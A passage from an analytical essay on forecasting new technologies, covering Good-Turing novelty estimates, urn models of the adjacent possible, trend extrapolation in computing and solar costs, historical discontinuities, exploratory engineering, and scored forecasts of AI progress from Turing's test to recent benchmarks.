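No physical fact determines which sorting is right. A propeller and a jet engine both push air backwards, so a historian could count them as one principle, though Arthur counts them as two. An estimate of zero for the broad fields means only that the next breakthrough will probably belong to one of the five, which may be true but useless. The planner should choose a sorting that suits the decision, and do so before she sees the result.

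The standard theory assumes that every item is an independent draw from one fixed distribution, as *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) spells out. Breakthroughs violate both assumptions. They are not independent, since fission made plutonium reactors possible, and their distribution changes, since governments now spend far more on research than anyone did in 1800. The historian's list is not a random sample either. If surprising inventions are more likely to get into the history books, the list will contain too many principles that appear once, and the estimate will be too high.

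A related formula, by Good and George Toulmin, estimates how many new kinds will turn up in a longer run of future items. If the future run is *t* times as long as the sample, and *N*₂, *N*₃ and so on are the numbers of kinds seen twice, three times and so on, the estimate is

*tN*₁ − *t*²*N*₂ + *t*³*N*₃ − *t*⁴*N*₄ + …

For the historian's next twenty breakthroughs, *t* is a half and the formula gives between four and five new principles. For the next forty it gives six. For the next eighty it gives minus 312, because the powers of *t* become much larger than everything else in the formula. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) warns that the estimate can become unstable once the future run is longer than the sample. So a forecaster with a century of records cannot safely use it to predict much beyond the next century's worth of breakthroughs.

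### Making room for a new idea

When someone thinks of a new possibility, the forecaster has to revise the existing probabilities to include it. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) proposes a rule for doing this. The probabilities of the old possibilities all fall by the same proportion, so the ratios between them stay the same.

Suppose a forecaster is considering what will power most long flights in 2060. She gives hydrogen a probability of 0.6 and batteries 0.4. Then she hears of synthetic kerosene for the first time and gives it 0.2. The other two must now share 0.8, so hydrogen falls to 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and batteries to 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. Hydrogen is still one and a half times as probable as batteries.

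The 0.2 does not come from the rule. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) note in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* that the rule does not fully determine the new probabilities, and they add an assumption to narrow them down.

Steele and Stefánsson's more basic objection is that a new idea can change the relative probabilities of the old possibilities. In one of their examples, a man's partner says she is working late, and he then sees her go into his best friend's house. He concludes that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which the man had not thought of. An affair now seems less probable to him compared with the two simply being friends. This change breaks the rule, even though it is not irrational.

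The aircraft forecast can go wrong in the same way. The forecaster may have favoured hydrogen because she expected batteries to stay too heavy for long flights. Synthetic kerosene would also do well in that case, so its 0.2 should come mainly from hydrogen's probability. If all of it does, hydrogen and batteries end up at 0.4 each.

A defender could say that in such cases the person first adds the new possibility, keeping the ratios between the old probabilities, and then learns something that changes those ratios. Steele and Stefánsson reply that nothing happens between the two steps that the person could learn from. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, divides the process differently, arguing that one must first settle how the set of possibilities changes and only then ask how beliefs should extend to it. Schipper (2025) shows that a person who follows the rule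 may still appear to break it if she is slightly unsure of her original probabilities, because a new idea can lead her to replace them with another set.

Steele and Stefánsson think the rule still holds when the new idea doesn't affect how the old possibilities compare. But new principles often do affect this. When Szilard thought of the chain reaction in 1933, he had made no new measurement, but the idea alone gave him reason to think nuclear power more likely relative to other future energy sources. The rule is therefore safest when the new idea matters little to the rest of the forecast.

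### Novelties that lead to more novelties

Good and Turing's method treats each surprise as if it had no effect on later ones. The biologist Stuart Kauffman, who studied how molecules and living things evolve, started from the opposite idea. *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's laws are determined by the expansion* (2018) describes his *adjacent possible* as the set of things "one step away from what actually exists". When one of them becomes real, other things become one step away. A nuclear reactor, for example, entered this set sometime between 1930 and the spring of 1939.

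Francesca Tria and colleagues turned this into a mathematical model in *The dynamics of correlated novelties* (2013). The model starts with an urn that contains a few balls, all of different colours. Someone draws a ball at random, writes down its colour, and puts it back with ρ extra balls of the same colour, which makes that colour more likely to come up again. If the colour has never come up before, they also add ν + 1 balls in colours that the urn has never contained, which represent the new adjacent possible.

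The growth law follows from counting balls. Let *D* be the number of different colours drawn after *t* draws. Each new colour uses up one undrawn colour and adds ν + 1, so the urn holds about ν*D* balls in colours that nobody has drawn. If *D* is small compared with *t*, the urn holds about ρ*t* balls altogether. The chance that the next colour is new is therefore about ν*D* ÷ ρ*t*. A quantity that grows at this rate follows a power law:

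*D* ∝ *t*<sup>ν/ρ</sup>

This holds when ν is less than ρ. When ν is greater, new colours make up a steady share of all draws. In an earlier urn model by Fred Hoppe, new colours appeared without bringing any others with them. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) points out that the number of colours grows much more slowly in Hoppe's model than in this one.

| What a new colour adds to the urn | Growth in the number of different colours |
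|---|---|
| No further new colours (Hoppe) | Like the logarithm of *t* |
| Further new colours, with ν less than ρ | Like *t*<sup>ν/ρ</sup> |
| Further new colours, with ν greater than ρ | In proportion to *t* |

If ν is half of ρ, the exponent is a half, and it takes four times as many draws to double the number of colours. New colours never stop appearing, but they become rarer. If the historian's breakthroughs followed this law, the eighteen principles in the first forty would grow to about 31 in the first 120, so the next eighty breakthroughs would bring about thirteen new principles. This is a more sensible answer than minus 312, but it depends on the exponent staying the same, just as any extrapolated trend depends on its past rate continuing.

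The order of events matters in this model because an early novelty makes later ones possible. *Damping effect in innovation processes* (2021) notes that the urn's sequences are generally not exchangeable, so the same draws in a different order may have a different probability. Good and Turing's method ignores order, so it discards information that would be useful if Kauffman is right.

Tria and colleagues found that the model fitted several large sets of data, including words in books, edits to Wikipedia and the songs people play online. Most of these novelties are small. A song can be new to a listener, for example, without anyone needing a new concept. The fit shows that one novelty often leads to another in everyday activity. It is weaker evidence about discoveries of scientific principles, which are far rarer and which nobody records as they happen.

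The colours in the urn also have no properties except being different from each other, so the model can give the chance that the next ball is a new colour but cannot distinguish nuclear energy from a new kind of zip. Good and Turing's method has the same limitation. The historian's 0.25 is the total probability of all the principles not yet seen, and it does not show how many there are or whether any would transform society.

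A planner needs both numbers. If the chance of a new principle stays at 0.25 and she expects four breakthroughs in the next decade, the chance that at least one of them will use a new principle is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68 per cent. That is a reason to keep some money uncommitted, but it is not enough to work out how much. Karni and Vierø (2016) extend their theory to people who expect to discover things they cannot now imagine, and who assign such discoveries both a probability and a value. The theory derives both from a person's choices. The value therefore reflects how much the planner hopes for or fears from the unknown, and she cannot use a historian's count or an urn to check whether she is right.

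## Can progress be forecast without knowing how it will be achieved?

The main reply to the flight argument is that a planner may be able to forecast what future discoveries will let people do without knowing the principles behind them. According to premise 5, experts cannot list the ideas they lack, but a planner does not need that list to forecast the cost of a calculation or the speed of a journey. If the cost has kept falling while inventors changed the mechanism several times, she can extend the trend without specifying the next mechanism.

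### Computing from relays to microchips

The usual example is computing. Early electrical computers used relays, which are switches moved by electromagnets. Valves, which control a current in a near-vacuum, replaced relays. Transistors then did the same job in a small piece of solid material, and integrated circuits put many transistors on one chip.

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, compared machines of all these kinds by how many standard calculations each could do per second, setting a person with pencil and paper at one. By this measure a typical machine of the 1950s scored 118,000, and one from the early 2000s about 840 billion. He also worked out what the calculations cost, after inflation. The table converts his logarithmic rates of decline in cost to ordinary percentages.

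| Period | Main mechanism | Yearly fall in the cost of a calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | Gears and levers, then relays | Under 1% |
| 1945–55 | Valves | 36% |
| 1955–65 | Valves, then transistors | 35% |
| 1965–75 | Transistors, increasingly on integrated circuits | 30% |
| 1975–85 | Microprocessors (whole processors on a chip) coming in | 19% |
| 1985–95 | Microprocessors | 52% |
| After 1995 | Microprocessors | 46% |

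The cost of computing kept falling at nearly the same rate when transistors replaced valves. Suppose a forecaster in 1955, before anyone had made an integrated circuit, had extended the trend of the previous ten years. She would have expected the cost to fall about 8,300-fold by 1975, and it fell about 2,600-fold. For 1985 she would have overestimated the fall by a factor of 33. For 2005 she would have predicted a 6-billion-fold fall, and the actual fall was 17-billion-fold. That is close for a fifty-year forecast, but partly by luck, because the slow years around 1980 and the fast ones after 1985 roughly cancelled out. She would also have needed better data than anyone had at the time, since Nordhaus fitted these rates half a century later.

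A forecaster in 1940 would have done far worse. Even assuming a generous 3 per cent improvement a year, she would have expected the cost of computing to fall about sevenfold by 2006, but it fell by a factor of several hundred billion. Nordhaus puts the break in the trend at about 1944, when electronic machines were replacing mechanical ones. The new trend continued through two more changes of mechanism after the war, but nobody could have predicted the change it began with by extending the earlier figures.

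The choice of measure matters too. Gordon Moore observed in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip had been doubling every year. This is a trend in one mechanism, and it must end when transistors cannot get any smaller. According to *Progress of computing* (2023), many people argue that physical limits are already slowing it. The cost of a calculation could keep falling after transistors stop shrinking if another mechanism takes over, but the trend line does not show whether a suitable one exists.

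### A random walk with drift

A forecaster who extends a trend also needs to know how far wrong she is likely to be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out a way to estimate this. They take *y*, the natural logarithm of a technology's cost, and assume that each year it changes by a fixed amount μ, called the drift, plus a random shock *n*:

*y*<sub>*t*</sub> = *y*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + μ + *n*<sub>*t*</sub>

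A drift of −0.10 means that the cost typically falls by about 10 per cent a year. The standard deviation of the shocks, *K*, measures their size. Statisticians call this a random walk because each year starts from wherever the last one ended. If a shortage pushes the cost up, the model's forecast continues from the higher cost instead of returning to the old line. A forecast from an ordinary trend line does return to it, which makes distant forecasts look too certain.

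To forecast τ years ahead, one averages the last *m* yearly changes to estimate the drift, multiplies by τ, and adds the result to today's *y*. The forecast can go wrong for two reasons:

- Future shocks accumulate. Each has variance *K*², so τ of them contribute τ*K*².
- The estimated drift is slightly off. An average of *m* changes has variance *K*²/*m*, and multiplying the drift by τ multiplies this by τ², which gives τ²*K*²/*m*.

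If the shocks are independent of one another, the variance of the error is the sum of the two:

variance = *K*²(τ + τ²/*m*)

Farmer and Lafond's figures for solar panels are a drift of −0.10 and a *K* of 0.15. With twenty years of data, the central forecast for twenty years ahead is *e*<sup>−2</sup>, or 14 per cent of today's cost. The variance is 0.15² × (20 + 20) = 0.9, so the standard deviation is about 0.95. One standard deviation either side of the centre gives a range from *e*<sup>−2.95</sup> to *e*<sup>−1.05</sup>, or about 5 to 35 per cent of today's cost. If the model is right, the true cost has about a two-in-three chance of falling in that range.

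Farmer and Lafond tested the method by making forecasts from various past dates, using only the six years of costs before each date and forecasting up to twenty years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts across 53 technologies to compare with actual costs. The errors grew roughly as the formula predicts as the forecasts reached further ahead, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted.

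The formula understates the errors because the shocks are not independent. A year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another, so Farmer and Lafond added a term for this and set its strength to match the errors they had found. With this term, the range in the solar-like example widens to 4–49 per cent of today's cost, and the chance that the cost will not fall in twenty years rises from about 2 per cent to 6 per cent.

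With this correction, the model describes the errors well, though progress more than eleven years ahead tended to be a little slower than forecast. The test was also easier than a real forecaster's task. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped the thirteen that had not clearly improved over the whole period, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop. The results stayed much the same when they removed half of the remaining 53 at random, but this does not show what the results would have been with the thirteen included.

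The test is also weaker evidence about changes of mechanism than it may seem. Nearly three-quarters of the 53 technologies are chemicals and metals, such as PVC and aluminium, which manufacturers mostly learned to make more cheaply by improving existing processes. DNA sequencing is an exception, because laboratories switched to a new method around 2008. Its cost fell faster than that of any other technology in the set, but its yearly scatter was 0.83, more than five times that of solar panels. A forecaster could still have extended the trend, but the range would have been too wide to be much use for planning.

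### Sudden jumps

The width of Farmer and Lafond's range depends on how much the cost has varied in the past. If a new principle brings a change unlike anything in the record, the range will be too narrow, and a smooth record will make it narrower still. AI Impacts, a research group, looked for sudden jumps in the history of other technologies to learn whether progress in artificial intelligence might jump too.

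AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) studied 38 trends and measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record has been rising by two units a year, and a machine built five years after the last record beats it by 200 units. That is 100 years of progress in five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts counted jumps of more than ten years and described those of at least 100 years as large.

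AI Impacts found 88 jumps, 39 of them large. Many of these were in patchy records where it was hard to say what the next figure should have been. Only fourteen of the large jumps were clear departures from the earlier trend, and ten events caused all fourteen. Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one large, clear jump. AI Impacts chose trends it thought likely to contain jumps, so the share of trends with one is probably lower among technologies in general.

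The results for flight and explosives depend heavily on what one measures:

| Measure | Event | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|
| Height reached by a man-made object | Balloon, 1784 | 1,032 years |
| Speed of carrying a military load across the Atlantic | First non-stop flight, 1919 | 351 years |
| Record airspeed, 1903–76 | Fairey Delta 2 jet, 1956 | 19 years |
| Explosive power per kilogram | Nuclear bomb, 1945 | About 7,000 years |
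| Explosive power per dollar | Nuclear bomb, 1945 | No clear jump |

Aircraft speeds rose fairly smoothly, yet aircraft caused a jump in the speed of Atlantic crossings equal to 351 years of progress at the earlier rate. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) attributes the jump to the limited range of early aircraft. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane was already about as fast as an ocean liner, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. Aircraft became faster every year without affecting the Atlantic record, because none could fly that far. The first that could was about four times as fast as the best ship.

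Someone who had followed the speed and range of aircraft separately could have anticipated this jump. Grace says the same of the intercontinental missile, which has to travel very fast to cover that distance. In each case, the forecaster would have needed to know about the new mechanism and follow its progress while it was still worse than the old one.

Nobody could have forecast nuclear weapons this way before 1939. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half the power of TNT to twice, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times its power. Before fission was discovered, there were no weaker fission bombs whose progress anyone could have followed.

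The lack of a clear jump in explosive power per dollar when nuclear weapons arrived gives some support to forecasting from trends, although AI Impacts regards that evidence as weak. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoothest in the things people care about most, because they search hard for small improvements and usually find some. Communications fits this pattern. The amount of information a line can carry, multiplied by the distance, never jumped by even ten years' worth of progress between 1840 and 2015, although engineers moved from telegraph wires to optical fibre. But a general in 1945 who looked only at the cost of explosives would have missed why the new bomb mattered, which was that one aeroplane could destroy a city.

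The counts also depend on which curve the forecaster extends. If ships had been growing at a steady rate, the steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of its time. Grace notes that naval ships had been growing faster and faster, and on a curve that allows for this, it was only 11 or 13 years ahead. But the same curve predicted ships of unlimited size within about a decade, and nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. The study counted only sudden advances, but a forecaster can be just as wrong about a trend that stops. After 1956 the airspeed record rose by an average of 129 miles per hour each year, and then the record set in 1976 stood for decades.

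### What known physics permits

By the spring of 1939, physicists knew how much energy fission releases and could calculate what a bomb might do if someone managed to build one. This was a better guide to explosives than the historical trend. Asking what the known laws of nature allow, whether or not anyone can make it yet, is another way to forecast without a finished design.

The Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky did this for space travel in 1903. A rocket moves by throwing burnt fuel backwards. If a rocket of mass *m* throws out a small mass d*m* at speed *u*, conservation of momentum requires that its own speed rise by d*v*, where

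*m* d*v* = *u* d*m*

The lighter the rocket gets, the more speed it gains from each kilogram of fuel. Adding up all the small gains, from the starting mass *m*<sub>0</sub> to the final mass *m*<sub>1</sub>, gives the rocket equation:

Δ*v* = *u* ln(*m*<sub>0</sub>/*m*<sub>1</sub>)

Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including what the rocket loses to gravity and air resistance on the way up. The equation then shows how heavy the rocket must be at the start for each kilogram that arrives:

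| Fuel | Typical exhaust speed | Starting mass per kilogram in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Gunpowder | 1 km/s | 12,000 kg |
| Kerosene and liquid oxygen | 3 km/s | 23 kg |
| Liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen | 4.4 km/s | 8.5 kg |

Gunpowder, which rocket makers had used for centuries, would not have worked. Tsiolkovsky proposed hydrogen and oxygen, although chemists had first liquefied hydrogen only in 1898. The kilogram in the last column includes the engine and the empty tanks, so a single-stage rocket could carry little cargo. Tsiolkovsky later described multistage rockets, which drop their empty tanks on the way. If two kerosene stages each supply half the speed, each needs to start at only 4.8 times its final mass, counting whatever it carries in both masses.

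The engineer Eric Drexler, who popularized the word "nanotechnology" in the 1980s, calls this kind of work *exploratory engineering*. Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler* quotes him describing it as a study of "the timeless implications of known physical law", with Tsiolkovsky as the example. As LessWrong's *Exploratory engineering* explains, a design in exploratory engineering leads only to knowledge of what a future factory could make, rather than to a product as in ordinary engineering.

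The method works when people can calculate how something would behave but cannot yet manufacture it. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) describes early rocketry this way. Nobody could build a large aerospace vehicle, but engineers understood rocket propulsion and could estimate how strong and heavy a big aluminium structure would be. They had the aim, the principle and an outline of the design. An exploratory engineer needs only one workable design to show that something is possible, while an impossibility verdict such as Newcomb's has to rule out every design.

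### Permitted is not the same as achieved

The rocket equation does not determine when rockets will be built. The first satellite reached orbit in 1957, fifty-four years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, on a rocket that the Soviet Union had developed to carry nuclear weapons. Tsiolkovsky could not have calculated from physics that a government would pay for such a rocket. Edge's *Drexler's Law* gives Drexler's view that technology "evolves toward limits set by physical law". Even if this is true in the long run, forecasters cannot use it to predict which physically possible machines people will build or how soon.

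Drexler's main forecast illustrates the problem. In *Nanosystems* (1992) he analysed factories that would build products by putting molecules together with atomic precision. The Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward* says that people could have conceived and analysed this technology using science that was already forty years old. Nobody has built such a factory. According to The Space Review, the US government's nanotechnology programme initially planned to fund such work but had dropped it by 2004. Drexler blames the lack of progress on misdirected money. He may be right, but we would expect the same claim if his analysis had overlooked a serious difficulty, and the delay alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

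People can also misread the physics. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. Grace reports that physicists took a 1957 theory to rule out superconductors above about 30 kelvin (30 degrees Celsius above absolute zero), but in 1987 researchers found one that worked above 90 kelvin. Tsiolkovsky is also a biased example, since he is famous because rockets succeeded. To find out how often exploratory engineering gives useful warning, someone would have to collect sound analyses of machines that physics permits, including forgotten ones, and count how many of the machines were built and when.

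Extending trends and studying physical limits will not reveal an aim that nobody has. Forecasters can extend a trend only if somebody is already measuring the quantity, and in 1894 doctors kept no record of how well they could see through flesh. The rocket equation helps only people who already want to leave the ground. Even when a trend holds, it can leave out what people will use the technology for, as happened with computing. Nordhaus notes that by 2000 a standard test of computer speed included calculations about the forces inside atomic nuclei, which the researcher who compared machines in 1966 would not have thought to include. A forecaster in 1955 could have come within a factor of three of the cost of a calculation in 2005 without foreseeing that people would use computers to send photographs or look for a restaurant.

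## What have forecasts of artificial intelligence shown?

Artificial intelligence, unlike X-ray imaging, was proposed as a goal long before anyone knew how to achieve it. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) described a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years, computers with about 10⁹ bits of storage would play it so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes of questioning.

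### Turing's forecast

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the game with 126 students and 158 people recruited online. In each round, an interrogator held two text conversations at once for up to five minutes, one with a person and one with a machine. Most of the machines were *large language models*, computer networks trained to predict text. Some received instructions to play a persona, a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives the results of 1,023 rounds.

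| Machine | Interrogators took it for the human | Interrogators chose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 73% | 27% |
| LLaMa 3.1, with persona | 56% | 44% |
| LLaMa 3.1, without | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, without | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o, without | 21% | 79% |

Jones and Bergen's standard was that interrogators should do no better than chance, and only the models with a persona met it in both groups. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa met Turing's easier threshold even without the persona, though not among the students alone. Turing's threshold is not very demanding, since ELIZA came within seven points of it and half the conversations had eight messages or fewer.

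Turing's forecast came true about a quarter of a century late. In earlier three-way tests, interrogators had correctly identified older language models more than 90 per cent of the time. The forecast fails under Fye and colleagues' rule, which allows an error of 30 per cent of the forecast period, because it would have had to come true between 1985 and 2015.

Turing's forecast was more accurate on hardware. An ordinary personal computer in 2000 had about 10⁹ bits of memory, as he had predicted. LLaMa 3.1, which passed his test, contains 405 billion adjustable numbers, which at 16 bits each take up about 6,500 times as much memory, though a smaller model might also pass. Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his view. He thought the main problem was programming, and estimated that sixty people each writing a thousand digits of program a day might finish in fifty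 years if they threw nothing away.

### Who foresaw the present method?

Turing wanted a faster method than employing sixty programmers. He suggested writing a simple program like a child's mind and teaching it, partly by reward and punishment. The teacher would often know little about what was going on inside the program, much as developers today know little about what goes on inside their networks. But Turing did not know what lessons to give, and recommended trying both chess and spoken English as starting points.

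Predicting text was the training task that worked. Developers show a network a passage, have it estimate what comes next, and adjust its parameters slightly to make the actual continuation more probable. They repeat this over an enormous amount of text.

Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist in Florida, had argued in the 1990s that prediction would be enough. Mahoney (1999), in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that completing "Roses are ___" seems to take the same knowledge as answering "What are roses?" He later put the argument more formally. Let *P*(*s*) be the probability that people would produce a string of text *s*. A machine that could calculate this for every string could also calculate the probability of an answer *a* to a question *q*:

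*P*(*a* | *q*) = *P*(*qa*) ÷ *P*(*q*)

If a perfect predictor of a person's answers chose its own answers with the probabilities it predicted, an interrogator could not distinguish them from the person's. Such a predictor would therefore pass Turing's test, but this does not show that anyone could build even a good one.

Mahoney also estimated how much training text the job would take. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, had found in 1950 that people predict English well enough to leave between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of uncertainty per character. In *The Cost of Natural Language Modeling*, Mahoney plotted the size of more than thirty language models against how well they predicted, and extended the trend to Shannon's range. He concluded that 10⁸ to 10¹⁰ characters would be enough. At about the same time, he built a text predictor from a neural network. Others usually avoided that method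 as too slow, according to his paper *Fast Text Compression with Neural Networks* (2000).

So by 2000 at least one person, Mahoney, had the aim, the main principle and a small working example. He did not foresee how much could be achieved by scaling it up. In *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (2006), he called it "an open question" whether a program could learn a language model from unlabelled text alone. He set the size of his benchmark at one gigabyte, partly because he expected models trained on more text to be worse, counting phrases instead of learning rules. Meta trained LLaMa 3.1 on roughly 6 × 10¹³ characters, some 6,000 times his upper estimate of the text needed to predict text as well as people do. The comparison is a little unfair to him, because holding a convincing conversation may take more.

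Others tried larger networks. In *Generating Text with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Martens and Hinton (2011) spent five days training a network on eight graphics processors to predict characters. They believed it was the largest application of a recurrent neural network to date. Ilya Sutskever later helped found OpenAI, which made GPT-4.5. Most language models now use the transformer, a design that dates from 2017.

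On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023, and that somebody had already written the key paper. Language models became that big thing in 2023, and the transformer paper had appeared six months before his forecast. Brooks admits that he was lucky with the date and had no idea that the next big thing would be language models. His forecast shows that someone can correctly predict that an advance will come, and when, without knowing how it will come about, although "the next big thing" is vague enough that several other developments could have fulfilled the prediction.

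The history of language models supports the weaker reading of premise 4, that experts miss ideas they could have described. Any AI researcher in 1999 could have followed Mahoney's argument. His idea is easy to pick out now because it worked, but a researcher at the time would have seen it beside many others, including Cyc, a project under way since the 1980s to write down common knowledge by hand.

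### Opposite lessons from flight

Brooks expects human-level AI to take ten or twenty times as long as the next most pessimistic expert does. He explains why in *An Analogy For The State Of AI* by comparing AI to flight. Deep learning, the training of large networks, is like the engine that made aeroplanes possible, and he expects it to change the world as much as they did. But he compares reaching human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon, which a better aeroplane can't do because the journey takes a rocket, which works on different principles. He adds that nobody knows how strong the gravity is, so nobody can say how hard the rocket will be to build.

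The comparison is a good reminder that steadily improving one machine may never lead to another. But physicists can explain that an aeroplane cannot reach the Moon because there is no air on the way. Brooks gives no such reason why trained networks must stop short of human ability, and he says he held that belief before he found the analogy. A reader of his essay added that there is nothing useful between the Earth and the Moon, whereas researchers may build many useful parts of a mind on the way to a whole one.

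Daniel Kokotajlo, now of the AI Futures Project, used flight to argue the other way in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021). He imagines a sceptic in the 1890s who lists everything nobody understands about birds, such as how they soar and keep their balance. An optimist replies that only engines' power-to-weight ratio really matters, and that people will fly soon after engines match the muscles of birds. Kokotajlo's graph of historical engines shows them reaching that point at about the time of the Wrights' first flight. He thinks network size and training length may matter in the same way for AI. On this view, the mysteries of the brain are hardly any evidence that AI is far off, because evolution produces complicated designs even where a simple one would do.

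Kokotajlo calls the case of flight weak evidence, and its details show why. Langley's machine crashed even though its engine was much lighter for its power than the Wrights'. Kokotajlo answers that insight decided who flew first, but not in which decade. That may be right, but one example is not enough to tell. He would like to see a study of other inventions that have a counterpart in nature.

Gwern draws a more general lesson from flight in *Technology Forecasting*. Balloons, propellers and rockets can all get people off the ground, so showing that one method fails does not show that flight is impossible. Suppose a project has four steps, and the planned method for each has an even chance of working. The plan's chance of success is 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. With three independent methods for each step, each with an even chance, a step fails only one time in eight, and the project's chance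 of success rises to 0.875⁴, or about 59 per cent.

This is the mistake that Newcomb made about the aeroplane. However, the calculation depends heavily on the methods being independent. If all three methods for a step need the same missing idea, having three is little better than having one. Gwern accepts that an argument for impossibility can succeed if it rests on a physical law, or if every approach requires the same difficult step. Sceptics about AI could use the second exception, but they would have to identify the step.

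### What can nobody do better than people?

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, particularly when the people work in teams. They think chance limits how well anyone can do at such tasks, and that people are already close to the limit. The AI Futures Project's reply compares this to seeing that the fastest runner reaches 25 miles per hour and concluding that this must be the speed of light. This is the closest the reply comes to the flight argument, and it does not mention flight itself.

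The AI Futures Project sees no reason to put the limit of forecasting ability at human level. Someone in 1980 would have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters, but researchers have since found people who do better and ways of combining their forecasts to improve them further. The group concedes that forecasting may still be close to its limit. One of its readers objected that its examples support the opposite view, because athletes and geniuses improve by smaller and smaller steps. He thought the group should instead use examples like computer chips, whose physical limits are much further away.

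So far the prediction has held. In a contest that the forecasting site Metaculus ran in early 2026, 173 automated forecasters answered 297 questions. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions and beat the best of the automated ones. The gap is not large. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that, as of October 2025, very accurate human forecasters had an average squared error of 0.081 and GPT-4.5 had one of 0.101. Always answering 50 per cent would give an error of 0.25. By then, language models were ahead of the average member of the public, but neither the contest nor this comparison shows where the limit is.

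Brooks (2017) complains instead that people who talk about very advanced AI do not know its limits, so they assume it has none, and nobody can prove them wrong. He compares them to Isaac Newton being handed an iPhone. Newton would see it glow, play music and display his own *Principia*, but he could not work out what else it might do. He might expect it to turn lead into gold, and he would not guess that it needs recharging.

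This objection is fair against anyone who answers every doubt by saying that the machine will be too clever for the doubt to matter. But not knowing a machine's limits is no evidence that the machine is far away. A claim that specifies a task and a date can also be tested without a mechanism. Brooks himself named a task in 2017, when he wrote that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student after one month of lessons, but within a few years programs could.

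### Forecasts that somebody has scored

Since about 2020, forecasters have made many predictions about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions for AI systems. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares one survey's median forecasts with the results at the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | AI research tasks | About right |
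| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | About right |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | Fairly close |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing faults in software | Fairly close |
| Cybench | Computer security | 20 points too low |

The Cybench forecasts were too low. Epoch AI's author guesses, from the reasons some respondents gave, that this was partly because people judged the test to be hard instead of extending the trend in earlier scores.

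The Forecasting Research Institute runs a larger exercise, a three-year panel of AI experts, members of the public and *superforecasters* (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). The panel's median forecast for 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, was 14 per cent. A model has already scored 33 per cent, though on an earlier set of problems, so the comparison is rough. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters also underestimated scores on three older benchmarks. Individual forecasts varied widely, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60 per cent on the hard problems by 2030.

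The AI Futures Project erred in the other direction, forecasting faster progress than has occurred. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might come to automate its own development. In February 2026 the group graded the early part and found that events were moving at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a figure it raised to 75 per cent in July. An event that the scenario places two years after publication would come after about 37 months at 65 per cent of the pace, or 32 months at 75 per cent.

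The AI Futures Project graded its own forecast, but the grade was not flattering. In a discussion of the results, it says it had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up programmers in early 2025, because it wrote before a study found that the tools were slowing some of them down. It suggests that the grade is therefore too harsh, since part of the error was in the starting point rather than the speed of progress. More importantly, the grade covers only the scenario's early months. The most dramatic events depend on AI systems that greatly speed up AI research, and benchmark results from 2025, good or bad, are little evidence about those events.

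The outcomes of longer forecasts are not yet known. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. The Institute defines this as AI that does better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. If it does arrive by then, the median expert expects it in 2050. The experts were forecasting what the panel will later agree on, which is not quite the same as forecasting what will happen. The Institute corrected its first report, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers noticed that the report had blurred this distinction in another question.

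### Is a concept still missing?

Some forecasters extend the trends in benchmarks, while others think the trends will stop because researchers lack an idea that further progress needs. The best-known of the second group is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. He thinks language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. In his view, a system must learn how the physical world behaves, mostly by watching it, and plan by predicting the effects of its actions.

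One of LeCun's arguments concerns errors. A language model produces its answer in small pieces, each of which depends on the pieces before it. If each piece has a chance *e* of leaving the set of acceptable answers, and there is no way back, the chance that an answer of *n* pieces is acceptable is

(1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>

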